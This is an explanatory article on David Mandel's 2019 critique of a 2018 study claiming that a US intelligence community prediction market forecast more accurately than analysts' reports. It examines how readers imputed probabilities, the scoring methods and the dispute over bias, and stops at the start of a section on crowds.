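# David R. Mandel's critique of the claim that a US intelligence prediction market beat analysts' reports

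## The market, the reports and the 2018 study

In a prediction market, people trade shares in future events, and the price of a share serves as a forecast. From 2010 the US intelligence agencies ran one for their own staff on a classified network. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner reported that its forecasts were more accurate than the written reports of professional analysts. The Canadian psychologist David R. Mandel reanalysed their data in 2019 and argued that it was too soon to tell whether the market was more accurate.

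Stastny and Lehner (2018) published the study as *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. Both did the work at the MITRE Corporation, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the Defense Department and other US agencies. By the time the paper came out, Stastny was at Capital One and Lehner was on loan to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the intelligence agencies' research arm, as its chief officer for test and evaluation. IARPA had funded the study and helped to launch the prediction market. In an earlier paper, *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman wrote that many people in the intelligence community resist scientific measurement of forecast accuracy and prefer to judge analyses by critical review.

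According to the magazine Policy Options, David R. Mandel works in Toronto as a senior scientist for Defence Research and Development Canada. He is also an adjunct psychology professor at York University. He made his critique in a 2019 commentary whose title begins *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is*. He had already written several papers on the limitations of traditional intelligence analysis, and had recommended that the agencies look closely at statistical methods that pair well with prediction markets. Stastny and Lehner, who wrote the 2018 study, replied that September in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)* (Lehner and Stastny, 2019).

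### How the market worked

The Intelligence Community Prediction Market, or ICPM, was open only to US government intelligence analysts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). They explain the market's prices using the example of a share that pays $1.00 if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon by a given date. If the share trades at $0.60, the traders as a group put the chance of a test at roughly 60%. An analyst who thinks the true chance is 75% should buy, because a share that costs $0.60 would then pay $0.75 on average, and the buying pushes the price up. An analyst who thinks the chance is 40% should sell, which pushes the price down. The price settles where buying and selling balance.

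The ICPM used points instead of dollars to avoid conflicts of interest. Public sites had worked the same way for years. A journalist tried one of them, Inkling Markets, for Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015). The journalist bought shares in elections and wars with fake cash, and good guesses earned only a higher place on a leaderboard.

Ordinary exchanges need a seller for every buyer, which is difficult on a classified network, where few people can take part. One remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade. The ICPM set prices with the logarithmic market scoring rule, according to a footnote in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of forecasting studies by technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022). Under that rule, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *q*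 receives *b* × ln(*q*/*p*) points if the event happens and *b* × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) points if it does not. The second amount is a loss whenever *q* is above *p*. The operator sets the constant *b*, which determines how many points it takes to shift the price. With *b* at 100, a trader who pushes a price from 50% to 70% gains about 34 points if the event happens and loses about 51 if it does not. Traders can expect to gain from that trade only if they believe the probability is above about 60%, and they maximize their expected points on each trade by moving the price to the probability they believe.

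Stastny and Lehner say the market had thousands of participants, several hundred of whom traded frequently and regularly. Samotin and colleagues give totals of 4,300 people and an estimated 190,000 forecasts. The market's funding ended in 2020.

### From a paragraph to a question

The rival forecasts came from analysis reports, the finished written assessments that agencies send to policymakers and commanders. Analysts do not usually put numbers in these reports. A spokesman for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told Washingtonian that analysts use "estimative language" to describe how likely an outcome is. He distinguished this from prediction, by which he meant a definite statement that something will happen at a certain place and time.

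Most earlier contests between crowds and experts had made the experts give numbers. Stastny and Lehner thought this could put experts at an unfair disadvantage, since they don't normally communicate in numbers. They wanted to score the forecasts that analysts actually publish.

They took 41 reports that agencies had published between October 2012 and May 2014, covering more than 30 geopolitical regions. Each of these prestigious reports gave the consensus of several analysts from several agencies, whose colleagues considered them among the most expert on the subject. Each combined a long assessment of the forces driving events with forecasts based on it.

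The reports are not public, so the paper uses an invented passage about "Country X". In it, analysts assess "with moderate confidence" that the country will be more at risk of widespread internal violence in the next year. They "cannot rule out" that elements of Group 1 might seek to confront Group 2's militia, and say this could provoke a violent response and lead to widespread fighting.

It is hard to infer the probability of any event from this passage, because "more at risk" is a comparison and the passage gives no starting level. Stastny and Lehner take it to mean that the analysts have moderate confidence that Country X *would experience* widespread violence, which is a stronger claim than that the risk will increase.

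Prediction market questions must have outcomes that can be settled, so the researchers turned such passages into questions. They used the Country X passage to ask whether there would be a lethal confrontation between the two groups before 1 January 2014. A confrontation counts as lethal if it kills at least 100 members of the two groups within one week, and a major news source has to confirm it. The terms also specify the deadline to the second. This question is much narrower than the original passage. Widespread violence could break out in Country X without any clash between these two groups, and the groups could fight for months without 100 deaths in a single week. Stastny and Lehner say that such questions are often indicators for a wider topic.

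Seventy-one of the questions had this precise form. The other 28, labeled "fuzzy" in the paper, stayed closer to the analysts' wording, such as "Will elements of Group 1 seek to confront Group 2's militia?" Fuzzy questions had no fine print, and the market's administrators decided at their own discretion whether the event had happened. The authors took no part in those decisions.

The government organisation behind the report reviewed each question before it went live and could edit it. Its reviewers mostly worked on the definitions of vague terms. The researchers wrote 105 questions. They dropped two that the administrators could not resolve and four that they had distributed to readers incorrectly, which left 99. Of these, 96 were yes-or-no questions and three had three possible outcomes.

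### The readers and their four estimates

The market produced a probability for each question automatically. To get probabilities from the reports, Stastny and Lehner adapted a method that Lehner and others had used in 2012. They recruited five people to read the reports and judge what probability the text implied. These readers, whom Mandel calls "imputers", had significant experience in intelligence analysis or policy and were among the small group with access to all of the reports. They did not take part in the market, and none of them knew the subjects of the reports as well as the analysts who wrote them.

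For each question, a reader gave four estimates in a fixed order:

1. An initial personal probability, before opening the report: how likely the reader thought the event was.
2. An imputed probability, after reading the whole report: how likely the report implied the event was. The instruction was to "consider only what is written in the analytical product".
3. An imputed probability in light of current events: what the report implied once the reader took account of anything that had happened since its publication.
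4. An updated personal probability: the reader's own forecast again, now with the report in mind.

The main comparison uses the imputed probability (number 2) to represent the report. The study collected the two personal probabilities to check whether readers' opinions influenced how they interpreted the reports, and whether the reports changed those opinions.

The readers had demanding jobs and gave what time they could, so no question went to all five. Seventeen questions had four readers, 26 had three, 40 had two and 16 had one, an average of about 2.4 readers per question. For more than half of the questions, one or two people supplied the number used to represent a report that several agencies had agreed on.

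The market price changed with every trade, so Stastny and Lehner had to choose which price to use. The administrators stored a snapshot of each price every day, and Stastny and Lehner matched each reader's answer with the snapshot from the day the reader submitted it. Readers usually answered within a month, while most questions stayed open for several months to a year. The comparison therefore mostly uses prices from early in each question's life, before the approaching deadline made the outcome easier to guess.

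### Two ways to score a forecast

Stastny and Lehner scored every forecast in two ways. Absolute error is the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the square of that gap. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it does not happen, the absolute error is 0.70 and the Brier score is 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49. If it does happen, the scores are 0.30 and 0.09. Lower scores are better on both measures, and a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets an absolute error of 0.50 and a Brier score of 0.25.

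Absolute error is easier to picture than the Brier score, but it rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance, stating 70% gives an expected absolute error of 0.7 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.42, while stating 100% gives only 0.30. On the Brier score, stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21 and stating 100% gives 0.30. Statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule because forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe.

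Researchers must also choose how to combine several readers' answers to the same question. They can average the probabilities and score the average, or score each reader and average the scores. Both methods give the same absolute error on a yes-or-no question, but they can give different Brier scores. If two readers say 20% and 60% and the event does not happen, their average of 40% has a Brier score of 0.16, while their individual scores of 0.04 and 0.36 average 0.20. Averaging the probabilities first helps because squaring gives large errors more weight, and an average has fewer of them. Stastny and Lehner tried both methods with both measures and found substantively identical results. They printed only the absolute errors, calculated after averaging the readers' probabilities.

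### The result

The market's prices were closer to what happened. Over all 99 questions their mean absolute error was 0.302, against 0.416 for the imputed probabilities.

| Questions | Number | Imputed probabilities | Market | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99 | 0.416 | 0.302 | 0.114 |
| Precise | 71 | 0.412 | 0.305 | 0.107 |
| Fuzzy | 28 | 0.427 | 0.300 | 0.127 |

On average, the market gave a probability of 69.8% to the outcome that occurred, and the readers' imputations gave it 58.4%. If the two sources were equally accurate, a gap at least this large over 99 questions would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The gap is also statistically significant in each subset. It was slightly wider on the fuzzy questions, so the market's lead did not depend on rewriting the analysts' language more precisely.

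Stastny and Lehner tested an obvious alternative explanation for the market's lead, that traders had fresher information. A report includes only what its analysts knew when they finished it, whereas traders could read cables that arrived later. Each question went up on the market between 13 and 237 days after its source report was published. If fresher information explained the market's lead, the lead should have grown with the delay, but it shrank. It averaged 0.170 for questions posted within 35 days, 0.117 for those posted after 36 to 50 days, and 0.017 for those with longer delays. This pattern counts against the explanation, although it also means that the market had almost no lead on the 24 questions with the longest delays.

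The readers' third estimate provided another check because it let them update the report with current news. Its mean error was 0.394, so the news closed about a fifth of the gap between the imputed probabilities and the market. The remaining gap was still statistically significant. Stastny and Lehner allowed that the market's participants may collectively have known more than the analysts who wrote the reports, and they regarded this as a characteristic of prediction markets.

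They concluded that the market was significantly more accurate than the reports as the readers understood them. They credited the forecasting method, since newer information could explain at most part of the lead. They also wrote that the result fitted earlier research on the wisdom of crowds, and that crowds generally forecast better than experts, however the experts express themselves.

Stastny and Lehner did not propose abolishing the reports. They found that readers who moved their own forecasts away from what a report implied usually moved them in the right direction, and took this as a sign that the analysis in the reports was useful even where the forecasts were not. They imagined using crowd methods to forecast events and written analysis to help decision makers understand why those events would happen.

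## Whether the readers' own opinions shaped the numbers

The market's lead of 0.114 was measured against five people's interpretations of the reports. If those readers mixed in their own expectations, the market was being compared with a blend of the analysts' forecasts and the readers' own. Mandel thought the blend was mostly the readers' opinions. Lehner and Stastny replied that the readers' opinions explained only about 12% of the variation in the imputed probabilities.

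### Where the method came from

Imputation began as a way to score forecasts that weren't written to be scored. In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) worked with forecasts such as one by Stratfor, a private intelligence company, that gave an Iranian cleric "a fair chance" of entering the Assembly of Experts. A fair chance could mean 20%, 50% or 80%, so they had several experienced readers each read the documents and estimate the probability the text implied, then averaged the answers.

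They tried this on 14 documents, including two declassified National Intelligence Estimates. The readers agreed fairly well. When the same three readers assessed 201 events, the intraclass correlation was 0.70, meaning roughly 70% of the variation in individual answers came from differences between events and the rest from the readers. With six readers and 50 events, it was 0.62.

How closely the readers agreed depended on the wording. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, analysts wrote that Syria "continues to provide safe haven" for Iraqi Baathists, and the three readers put the chance of this continuing at 90%, 95% and 70%. The analysts also wrote that Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish haven in northern Iraq, and the readers put the chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%. The second phrase describes Turkey's intent, so each reader had to guess how strong a forecast of success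 it implied.

Stastny and Lehner based their 2018 study on the rule that if readers' answers cluster tightly, their average fairly reflects the report's text, whatever the analysts meant. If the answers vary widely, the report did not make a meaningful forecast. Two or more readers answered 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their imputed probabilities differed by 0.5 or more, as when one reader sees 20% and another 70%. By that rule, the reports made no meaningful forecast on about a quarter of these questions, yet Stastny and Lehner kept all 22 in the comparison. The average of 20% and 70% is 45%, which receives a middling penalty whatever happens. Another 16 questions had only one reader, so there was no agreement to check.

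Variation in the readers' numbers alone doesn't show that their opinions influenced them, because people also interpret words differently. According to the 2019 review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most people interpret such words consistently but differ a great deal from one another. For example, one person takes "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Some of the studies it covers also found that people interpret the same phrase differently depending on how common they think the event is. A reader's beliefs could therefore affect the number even if the reader tried to set them aside.

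### The order of the questions

In the 2012 work, readers gave personal probabilities for only three of the 14 documents, and did so after imputing. Stastny and Lehner reversed the order, so every reader had already answered the same question on the same 0-to-100 scale before reading the report.

Mandel called it "psychologically implausible" that readers could then put their own forecasts aside. He pointed out that even judges cannot effectively disregard inadmissible evidence when they know they should. The experiments behind this remark support it only in part. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski found that judges had trouble ignoring five kinds of information, including demands disclosed in a settlement conference and conversations between lawyer and client. The information swayed judges even when they had ruled it inadmissible themselves.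 But the judges could ignore evidence obtained in violation of a defendant's right to counsel. They could also ignore what a search had found when deciding whether there had been probable cause for it. This last task looks fairly close to imputation, since the judge must assess what one body of information supports while knowing something else.

Mandel also cited research on mental contamination, the term that the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke used for unwanted influences on judgment that people can't see or can't control. In a passage that Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010) quotes, Wilson and Brekke report that when people are warned about such an influence, some correct fully, some too little, some too much and some not at all. For example, people who realised that an arbitrary event had made them think of kindness rated a person as less kind than they normally would. Mandel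 inferred that readers who tried to suppress their own forecasts would add noise to their imputations. A correlation between opinions and imputations can therefore miss some of the distortion, because readers who overcorrect move their imputed probabilities away from their own forecasts, which can cancel out other readers' shifts toward theirs.

Mandel's third source was work on substitution, in which people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. Extracting one probability from a whole report is hard, and these readers already had a number of their own in the right format, so Mandel expected them to use it automatically. He added that Stastny and Lehner had not examined whether a reader who imputed a probability from the same report twice would give the same answer (test-retest reliability).

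Lehner and colleagues had earlier found some evidence that readers can set their knowledge aside. For 11 of their documents, the readers worked years after the events and might have known the outcomes. If that knowledge had influenced their estimates, they should have given much higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that did not. Among comparable Stratfor documents, the difference was only 0.15 for those read after the events, compared with 0.37 for those read beforehand. This is a weak test, because the two groups of documents came from different years and the later forecasts may have been better. Lehner and colleagues advised future researchers to include some readers who knew nothing about the subject, but all five readers in 2018 were experienced professionals.

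### Measuring the influence

Stastny and Lehner anticipated this concern and tested whether readers' own opinions influenced the probabilities they imputed. For each question with at least two readers, they averaged the imputed probabilities and checked whether each reader's personal and imputed probabilities fell on the same side of that average. In their example, three readers hold personal probabilities of 30%, 50% and 60% and impute 20%, 30% and 70%, so the average imputation is 40%. The first and third readers count as matches because the first is below 40% on both probabilities and the third is above it on both. The second is a mismatch because 50% is above the average and 30% is below it. If opinions have no influence, matches and mismatches should be equally common. Stastny and Lehner counted 129 matches (61%) and 82 mismatches (39%).

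They gave the size of this effect as Cohen's *d* of about 0.11, called it small, and concluded that the readers had done "a reasonable job" of putting their views aside. The label *d* may be wrong, because 0.11 is the difference between 61% and 50%, which statisticians call Cohen's *g*. The usual benchmarks for *g* are 0.05 for a small effect and 0.15 for a medium one.

The test can also miss the influence of opinion. Forty of the 83 questions had exactly two readers, and unless the two agree, one imputation is above their average and the other below. If both readers personally thought the event very unlikely, so that both opinions are below the average, the result is one match and one mismatch, however strongly opinion influenced either reading. Such questions pull the total toward 50:50.

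Mandel used the ordinary correlation coefficient, *r*, which takes account of how far apart the numbers are. It is 0 when two sets of numbers have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together in a straight line, and its square is the share of variation they have in common. Over all 258 judgments, personal and imputed probabilities correlated at .52, a large effect by convention. The correlation was similar for the most accurate of the five readers (.49 over 75 questions) and the least accurate (.53 over 33). Across the five readers, mean Brier scores for personal forecasts and for imputations correlated at .98. Mandel concluded that the study had in effect compared the market with "five out-of-market analysts".

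A correlation of 0.52 doesn't support a claim that strong. Its square is 0.27, so nearly three quarters of the variation in the imputed probabilities had no linear relationship with the readers' opinions.

In their reply, Lehner and Stastny made the more basic objection that a correlation between a reader's opinions and a report's is no evidence of bias, because a sensible reader and a sensible report will both give a high probability to a likely event. Similarly, if you forecast the average temperature in Toronto for each month of the coming year and then copied the forecasts from a weather website, the two sets would correlate strongly because everyone knows that July is warmer than January, even though your opinion had no influence on the copying.

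The argument is right that the .52 can't distinguish between the two causes. But the comparison with Toronto assumes that there is a number to copy. Stastny and Lehner had themselves written in 2018 that opinions can affect an imputation only where a report leaves room for interpretation, and that these reports left a lot of room.

Lehner and Stastny tested for bias by comparing how strongly each reader's opinions correlated with that reader's own imputations and, as a baseline, with other readers' imputations. They argued that one reader's opinions cannot bias another reader's imputations, so any correlation between the two must come from the events.

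| Reader | Questions | Correlation with own imputations | Correlations with other readers' imputations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | .44 | .02 to .51 |
| 2 | 64 | .47 | −.40 to .38 |
| 3 | 27 | .46 | .22 to .27 |
| 4 | 41 | .15 | .23 to .46 |
| 5 | 26 | .73 | −.03 to .63 |

The weighted average was .43 within readers and .26 across them. Lehner and Stastny estimated that, "very roughly", imputation bias accounts for about 12% of the variance in imputed probabilities. They did not show the calculation, but the figure matches the difference between the squares: 0.43² − 0.26² = 0.185 − 0.068 = 0.117.

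This analysis is better than the 2018 test or the pooled correlation, but the 12% is uncertain. The comparisons between readers use as few as 15 shared questions, and two pairs of readers have no figure. With 20 questions, an observed correlation of .51 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about .09 to .78. The readers also differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. Reader 4's opinions correlated more strongly with the other readers' imputations than with Reader 4's own, which gives no sign of bias, while Reader 5's figure is high enough to suggest considerable bias.

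The baseline also has a flaw, which makes the bias look smaller. Analysts who follow the same news tend to hold similar opinions, and when readers share the opinions that bias them, the correlation across readers can contain imputation bias too. If the reports were blank pages and every reader wrote down a personal forecast as the imputation, the correlation within readers would be 1. If the readers' opinions correlated with one another at .6, the correlation across readers would be .6, and the same subtraction would give 1 − 0.36, or 64%, although the true answer would be 100%.

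The correlation within readers could also overstate the influence of their own opinions. A reader who interprets a vague question broadly, counting any skirmish as a "confrontation", will give it both a higher personal probability and a higher imputed one. This raises the correlation even if the reader's opinion about the likelihood of events did not affect how they interpreted the report. The 28 fuzzy questions were the most susceptible to this error.

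Lehner and Stastny did not address the .98 correlation. It is the most striking number in Mandel's commentary, and a later paper repeats it in a footnote as a reason for doubt, adding only that Lehner and Stastny responded. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares five people who answered different sets of questions, some harder than others. Suppose every reader copied the probabilities printed in the reports exactly, and one reader happened to get the topics on which events surprised everybody. That reader would score badly on both personal and copied forecasts, while a reader with predictable topics would score well on both. The correlation could then come close to 1 without any bias. Comparing readers only on questions they had in common would have removed this problem, though some pairs would have had few questions left.

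### Which way a bias would push

The readers' own forecasts were more accurate than their imputations, with a mean Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.252. A simple pull toward their own opinions should therefore have made the reports look more accurate than they were.

Suppose each imputed probability was one quarter the reader's own forecast and three quarters what the report alone would have conveyed. With squared errors, a blend never scores worse than the weighted average of its parts' scores. The readers' own forecasts scored 0.194 and the imputed probabilities scored 0.252, so the reports alone must have scored at least 0.271 (0.25 × 0.194 + 0.75 × 0.271 = 0.252). Any other weights also put the reports' own score above 0.252, if the mixture is the same on every question. Bias of this kind would have made the market's lead look smaller than it was.

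Noise in the readers' imputations, by contrast, could make the reports look less accurate than they were. Readers might have misjudged a phrase, or overcorrected for their own views on one question and undercorrected on the next. Mandel expected such a loss of accuracy, and the gap between the readers' two scores is consistent with it. The gap is equally consistent with the reports containing poor forecasts that the readers understood well. Repeating some of the imputations would have helped to show how much of the error was noise.

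### Whether a report has a true probability

Lehner and Stastny conceded that their study had offered no evidence that imputations were reliable, "much less that they are a valid measure" of a report's contents. But they objected to the word "valid" because it presupposes that each report implies one correct probability. An analyst who writes "fair chance" may have meant nothing more definite than that. Even if the analyst did have a number in mind, Lehner and Stastny saw no clear reason to judge the report by a number it didn't state. They said they had measured the accuracy of the reports as readers understood them.

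They held this position before Mandel's critique. In 2012 Lehner and colleagues said they were particularly interested in how "serious readers" interpret forecasts, and the 2018 rule about clustering disregards what the reports' writers intended. On this view, imputation bias would help explain the result but not invalidate it. If a policymaker half expects a war, reads an ambiguous report and concludes that war is 60% likely, then the report has conveyed a 60% chance to that policymaker.

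The defence still supports the practical claim that these five readers would, on average, have had more accurate probabilities if they had used the market's price instead of the number they inferred from the report. That holds whether the fault lay with the analysts' judgment, their writing or the readers.

It means giving up the 2018 paper's larger claim, that the crowd's forecasting method was better than the analysts'. If misreading is part of what the study measured, the analysts may have judged the events about as well as the market did, and the accuracy may have been lost when readers interpreted their reports. Lehner and Stastny accepted in their reply that misinterpretation might explain part of the gap. They still thought the ordinary advantage of crowds might be enough to explain it, because they judged from the 12% figure that the bias was small.

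Even the practical claim depends on readers' understanding being reasonably stable. If the same person would infer 30% from a report on Monday and 60% on Thursday, there is no settled understanding to score, so Mandel's point about reliability holds regardless of the argument over the word "valid". If one reader infers 20% and another 70%, the average of 45% doesn't match what either of them understood. The order of the questions also matters, because policymakers don't normally write down a probability before they open a report, and readers who have just done so may understand it differently.

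Lehner and Stastny also suggested using imputation on drafts, which avoids most of these difficulties because the analysts are still available to say what they meant. Analysts could give a draft to a few readers, ask what probabilities it implies, and tighten the wording if the answers are not what they intended. Printing a number would be more direct, but analysts have told Lehner and Stastny that readers mistake such numbers for the output of a formal statistical analysis.

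## How the readers' own forecasts scored against the market

The readers' personal probabilities also show how well five analysts could forecast the same events on their own. Stastny and Lehner compared these forecasts with the imputed probabilities but not with the market. Mandel compared them with the market using Brier scores and found almost no difference in accuracy.

| Forecast | Mean Brier score | Standard deviation | p-value against the market | Mean on precise questions only |
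|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.188 | 0.204 | – | 0.195 |
| Personal, before reading | 0.194 | 0.238 | .740 | 0.200 |
| Imputed | 0.252 | 0.273 | .001 | 0.254 |
| Imputed, with current events | 0.238 | 0.285 | .012 | 0.243 |
| Personal, after reading | 0.150 | 0.355 | .087 | 0.158 |

The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sources were equally accurate. Judged by p-values, the market clearly beat both kinds of imputed probability, but it didn't clearly beat the readers' own forecasts.

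Mandel pointed out that the readers had worked alone, while the market pooled many people's trades and let them exchange reasons. He concluded that the readers were about as skilled as the market's traders, "perhaps even better", and that they became less accurate only when they had to say what a report implied. If he is right, the market may have beaten the reports mainly because it is hard to infer forecasts from them, rather than because it pooled many people's judgments. Lehner and Stastny did not answer this point in their reply.

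### How close the tie is

A p-value of .740 doesn't prove that the readers and the market were equally accurate, because a small study can miss a real difference. Mandel doesn't give a confidence interval, which would be more useful, but his figures are enough to calculate one. The gap is 0.006 and the *t* statistic, which is the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.33, so the standard error is about 0.018. The 95% interval therefore runs from 0.03 in the readers' favour to 0.04 in the market's. This excludes a gap as large as the 0.064 between the market and the imputed probabilities, but the market could still have been moderately better than the readers.

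The interval is too narrow, however, because it was calculated as if Mandel's 258 pairs of scores were independent, when they come from only 99 questions. An event that surprised everyone worsened the scores of up to four readers at once, and nearly the same market price was counted up to four times. If the 258 pairs carry only as much information as 99 independent ones, the interval widens to between 0.05 in the readers' favour and 0.06 in the market's, and no longer clearly excludes a gap of 0.064.

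The number 258 is slightly puzzling, since the readers per question in the 2018 paper add up to 242. The other 16 may come from the three questions with three possible outcomes, if the data have a separate row for each outcome. Some rows would then be even less independent, because they would come from the same reader answering the same question.

The tie also depends on which five people took part. The most accurate reader had a mean Brier score of 0.145 over 75 questions, and the least accurate had 0.362 over 33, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by answering 50% every time. Mandel used this spread to argue that the apparent accuracy of traditional analysis depends on whether the readers are good forecasters, and a review repeated the point.

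The spread in the readers' scores also weakens Mandel's own comparison. His wording suggests that the scores are for personal forecasts. If so, removing the least accurate reader would improve the readers' average from 0.194 to about 0.17, and removing the most accurate would worsen it to about 0.21. Some of the spread may also be luck, since the readers answered different questions.

### The forecasts made after reading the reports

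Mandel wrote in both his abstract and his conclusion that the readers were "marginally more accurate" than the market once they had read the reports. The p-value is .087, above the usual threshold of .05 for significance, and it is .136 on the precise questions. A more serious problem is that the standard deviation is almost impossibly large.

A Brier score on a yes-or-no question lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of scores with mean *m* can't exceed √(*m*(1 − *m*)), apart from a tiny adjustment for sample size. For a mean of 0.150 the maximum is about 0.357, and Mandel reports 0.355. For the precise questions the maximum is about 0.365, and he reports 0.364. Heathers and Brown (2018), in *DEBIT*, used the same limit to check published results for data coded as 0 and 1.

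The standard deviation of the scores reaches its ceiling only if every score is 0 or 1, which means that every forecast was either 0% or 100%. With a standard deviation of 0.355, no more than about a dozen of the 258 forecasts could have been between 25% and 75%. But the same readers' forecasts had been fairly moderate before they read the reports, when the standard deviation of their scores was 0.238 and the ceiling was 0.395.

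The 2018 paper makes it hard to believe that the readers became almost certain about nearly everything. Stastny and Lehner counted 113 cases in which the updated forecast was more accurate than the reader's initial one and 91 in which it was less accurate. If the readers had become that certain, a mean score of 0.150 would imply that they were right about 85% of the time. Most of those correct forecasts should have been improvements, so improvements should have outnumbered declines by far more than 113 to 91.

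The problem is probably in the column of scores Mandel analysed, rather than a simple misprint in the standard deviation. The publisher's PDF and the web version give the same figures, and his *t* statistic of 1.72 is consistent with the large standard deviation. A standard deviation like that of the initial forecasts would have produced a *t* of about 2 or more.

Stastny and Lehner's data could settle this. The *Judgment and Decision Making* contents page, *Volume 13, Number 2, March 2018* (2018), lists a spreadsheet alongside their article. Unless a recalculation from it confirms the row, the claim that the updated forecasts beat the market deserves little confidence.

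### Comparison with the base rate

Of the 99 events, 18 happened, a base rate of 18%. Stastny and Lehner sorted the forecasts into five bands and gave the percentage of events in each band that happened. The table below converts their percentages into counts.

| Forecast | Imputed: questions | Imputed: events that happened | Market: questions | Market: events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
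| 0–20% | 19 | 4 | 33 | 1 |
| 20–40% | 29 | 1 | 35 | 4 |
| 40–60% | 22 | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 60–80% | 24 | 8 | 15 | 4 |
| 80–100% | 5 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

The market's prices and the imputed probabilities both implied far more events than occurred. If each forecast counts as the midpoint of its band, the prices implied about 35 events and the imputed probabilities about 43. Mandel found that the readers' personal forecasts were also too high, and linked this to a common tendency to give too little weight to low base rates. Stastny and Lehner thought their questions might have been unusually hard.

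When few of the forecast events happen, crude strategies score well. Someone who always answered 0% would have a Brier score of about 0.18. Always answering 18% would give about 0.15, although nobody could have known in advance that 18% was the right percentage. Neither paper includes these calculations.

Mandel's table gives more weight to questions with more readers, whereas these benchmarks count each question once, which may be why the market's 0.188 and the readers' 0.194 look slightly worse than always answering 0%. Scoring the bands at their midpoints lets every question count equally, and gives about 0.14 for the market and 0.22 for the imputed probabilities. By this measure, the market did slightly better than the best constant answer, while the imputed probabilities did worse than always answering 0%. The midpoints are approximate, but they also give mean absolute errors of 0.310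 for the market and 0.413 for the imputed probabilities, close to the published 0.302 and 0.416.

Much of that 0.08 gap comes from calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often events happened. Stastny and Lehner measured it with an index that averages the squared differences between each band's midpoint and the share of its events that occurred, so 0 is perfect. The index was 0.097 for the imputed probabilities and 0.047 for the market. Calibration is a component of the Brier score, so this difference accounts for 0.05 of the gap. The remaining 0.03 reflects the market's better separation of events that would happen from those that wouldn't. All six events with market probabilities above 80% happened. For the imputed probabilities, 4 of the 19 events in the lowest band happened, compared with only 3 of the 51 in the next two bands.

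The rescoring also casts doubt on the tie Mandel reported. His score for the imputed probabilities is higher than 0.22, as expected, because he scored each reader separately, and averaging the readers' probabilities first reduces squared error. But averaging should make little difference to the market's score, since readers of the same question mostly saw similar prices. Scoring readers separately also gives more weight to questions with more readers, but that could raise the market's score from about 0.14 to 0.188 only if the market did much worse on those questions. Neither paper explains the difference.

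If the market's score was really closer to 0.14, it did better than the readers, who scored 0.194. No published Brier score for the readers' own forecasts counts each question once, so the comparison remains uncertain. The market had a lower absolute error in the 2018 paper, at 0.302 against 0.371 for the readers' initial forecasts. Absolute error rewards overconfidence, so this difference isn't conclusive, but Mandel's claim that single analysts matched the market also needs checking against the spreadsheet.

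### Why the imputed probabilities were less accurate

The readers' own forecasts beat the probabilities they imputed to the reports by 0.058 on the Brier score, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (*t* = 3.66). Stastny and Lehner were not very surprised, because the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found in 2005 that deep expertise did not make people better at geopolitical forecasting. They therefore saw no reason to expect the analysts who wrote the reports to beat experienced readers. They also accepted that variation in the imputation task could have contributed to the gap.

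Tetlock had found specialists and well-informed outsiders about equally accurate. Mandel objected that this doesn't explain why outsiders would do significantly better than the experts the government had assigned to the topics. He thought it more likely that the readers had lost accuracy while trying to extract a number from the text.

Mandel also argued that if the imputed probabilities had faithfully reflected the reports, they should have been more accurate than the readers' own forecasts. But this assumes that the reports contained better forecasts than the readers could make themselves, which is part of what the study was trying to find out.

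The readers' disagreements are at least consistent with Mandel's explanation. Random misreading raises the expected Brier score by the variance of the errors, so adding 0.058 would take errors with a standard deviation of √0.058, or about 24 percentage points. If such errors were independent and followed a bell curve, readers of the same question would differ by 50 points or more on about 21 of the 83 questions with at least two readers. They differed by that much on 22.

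This doesn't show that misreading caused the gap. Readers can also disagree because a report is too vague to contain much of a forecast, and misreading such a report would lose little accuracy. The readers' own forecasts must have contained random error too, so it would be unfair to compare them with the imputations after removing noise only from the imputations.

When readers moved their personal forecasts toward the probability they had imputed to a report, they became more accurate 72 times and less accurate 81 times. This could be because the reports' forecasts were poor or because readers misunderstood good reports.

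Suppose analysts privately put an event at 20% and write that they "cannot rule out" it, and a reader takes this to mean 50%. Suppose instead that the analysts believe the chance is 50% and the reader understands them perfectly. If the event doesn't happen, the imputed probability scores 0.25 in both cases, although the analysts' own forecast would have scored 0.04 in the first. The study can't distinguish these cases because it did not collect the analysts' own probabilities.

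## What the result could say about crowds, and how it has been used since

Even if the market was more accurate than the reports, this may not be because it pooled many people's judgments. Mandel pointed out that intelligence reports pool judgments too. Analysts often write them in teams, colleagues and managers review them, and on important topics an agency may have other analysts argue against the conclusions. Each report in the 2018 study gave a consensus across agencies, so the study compared two ways of combining opinions.

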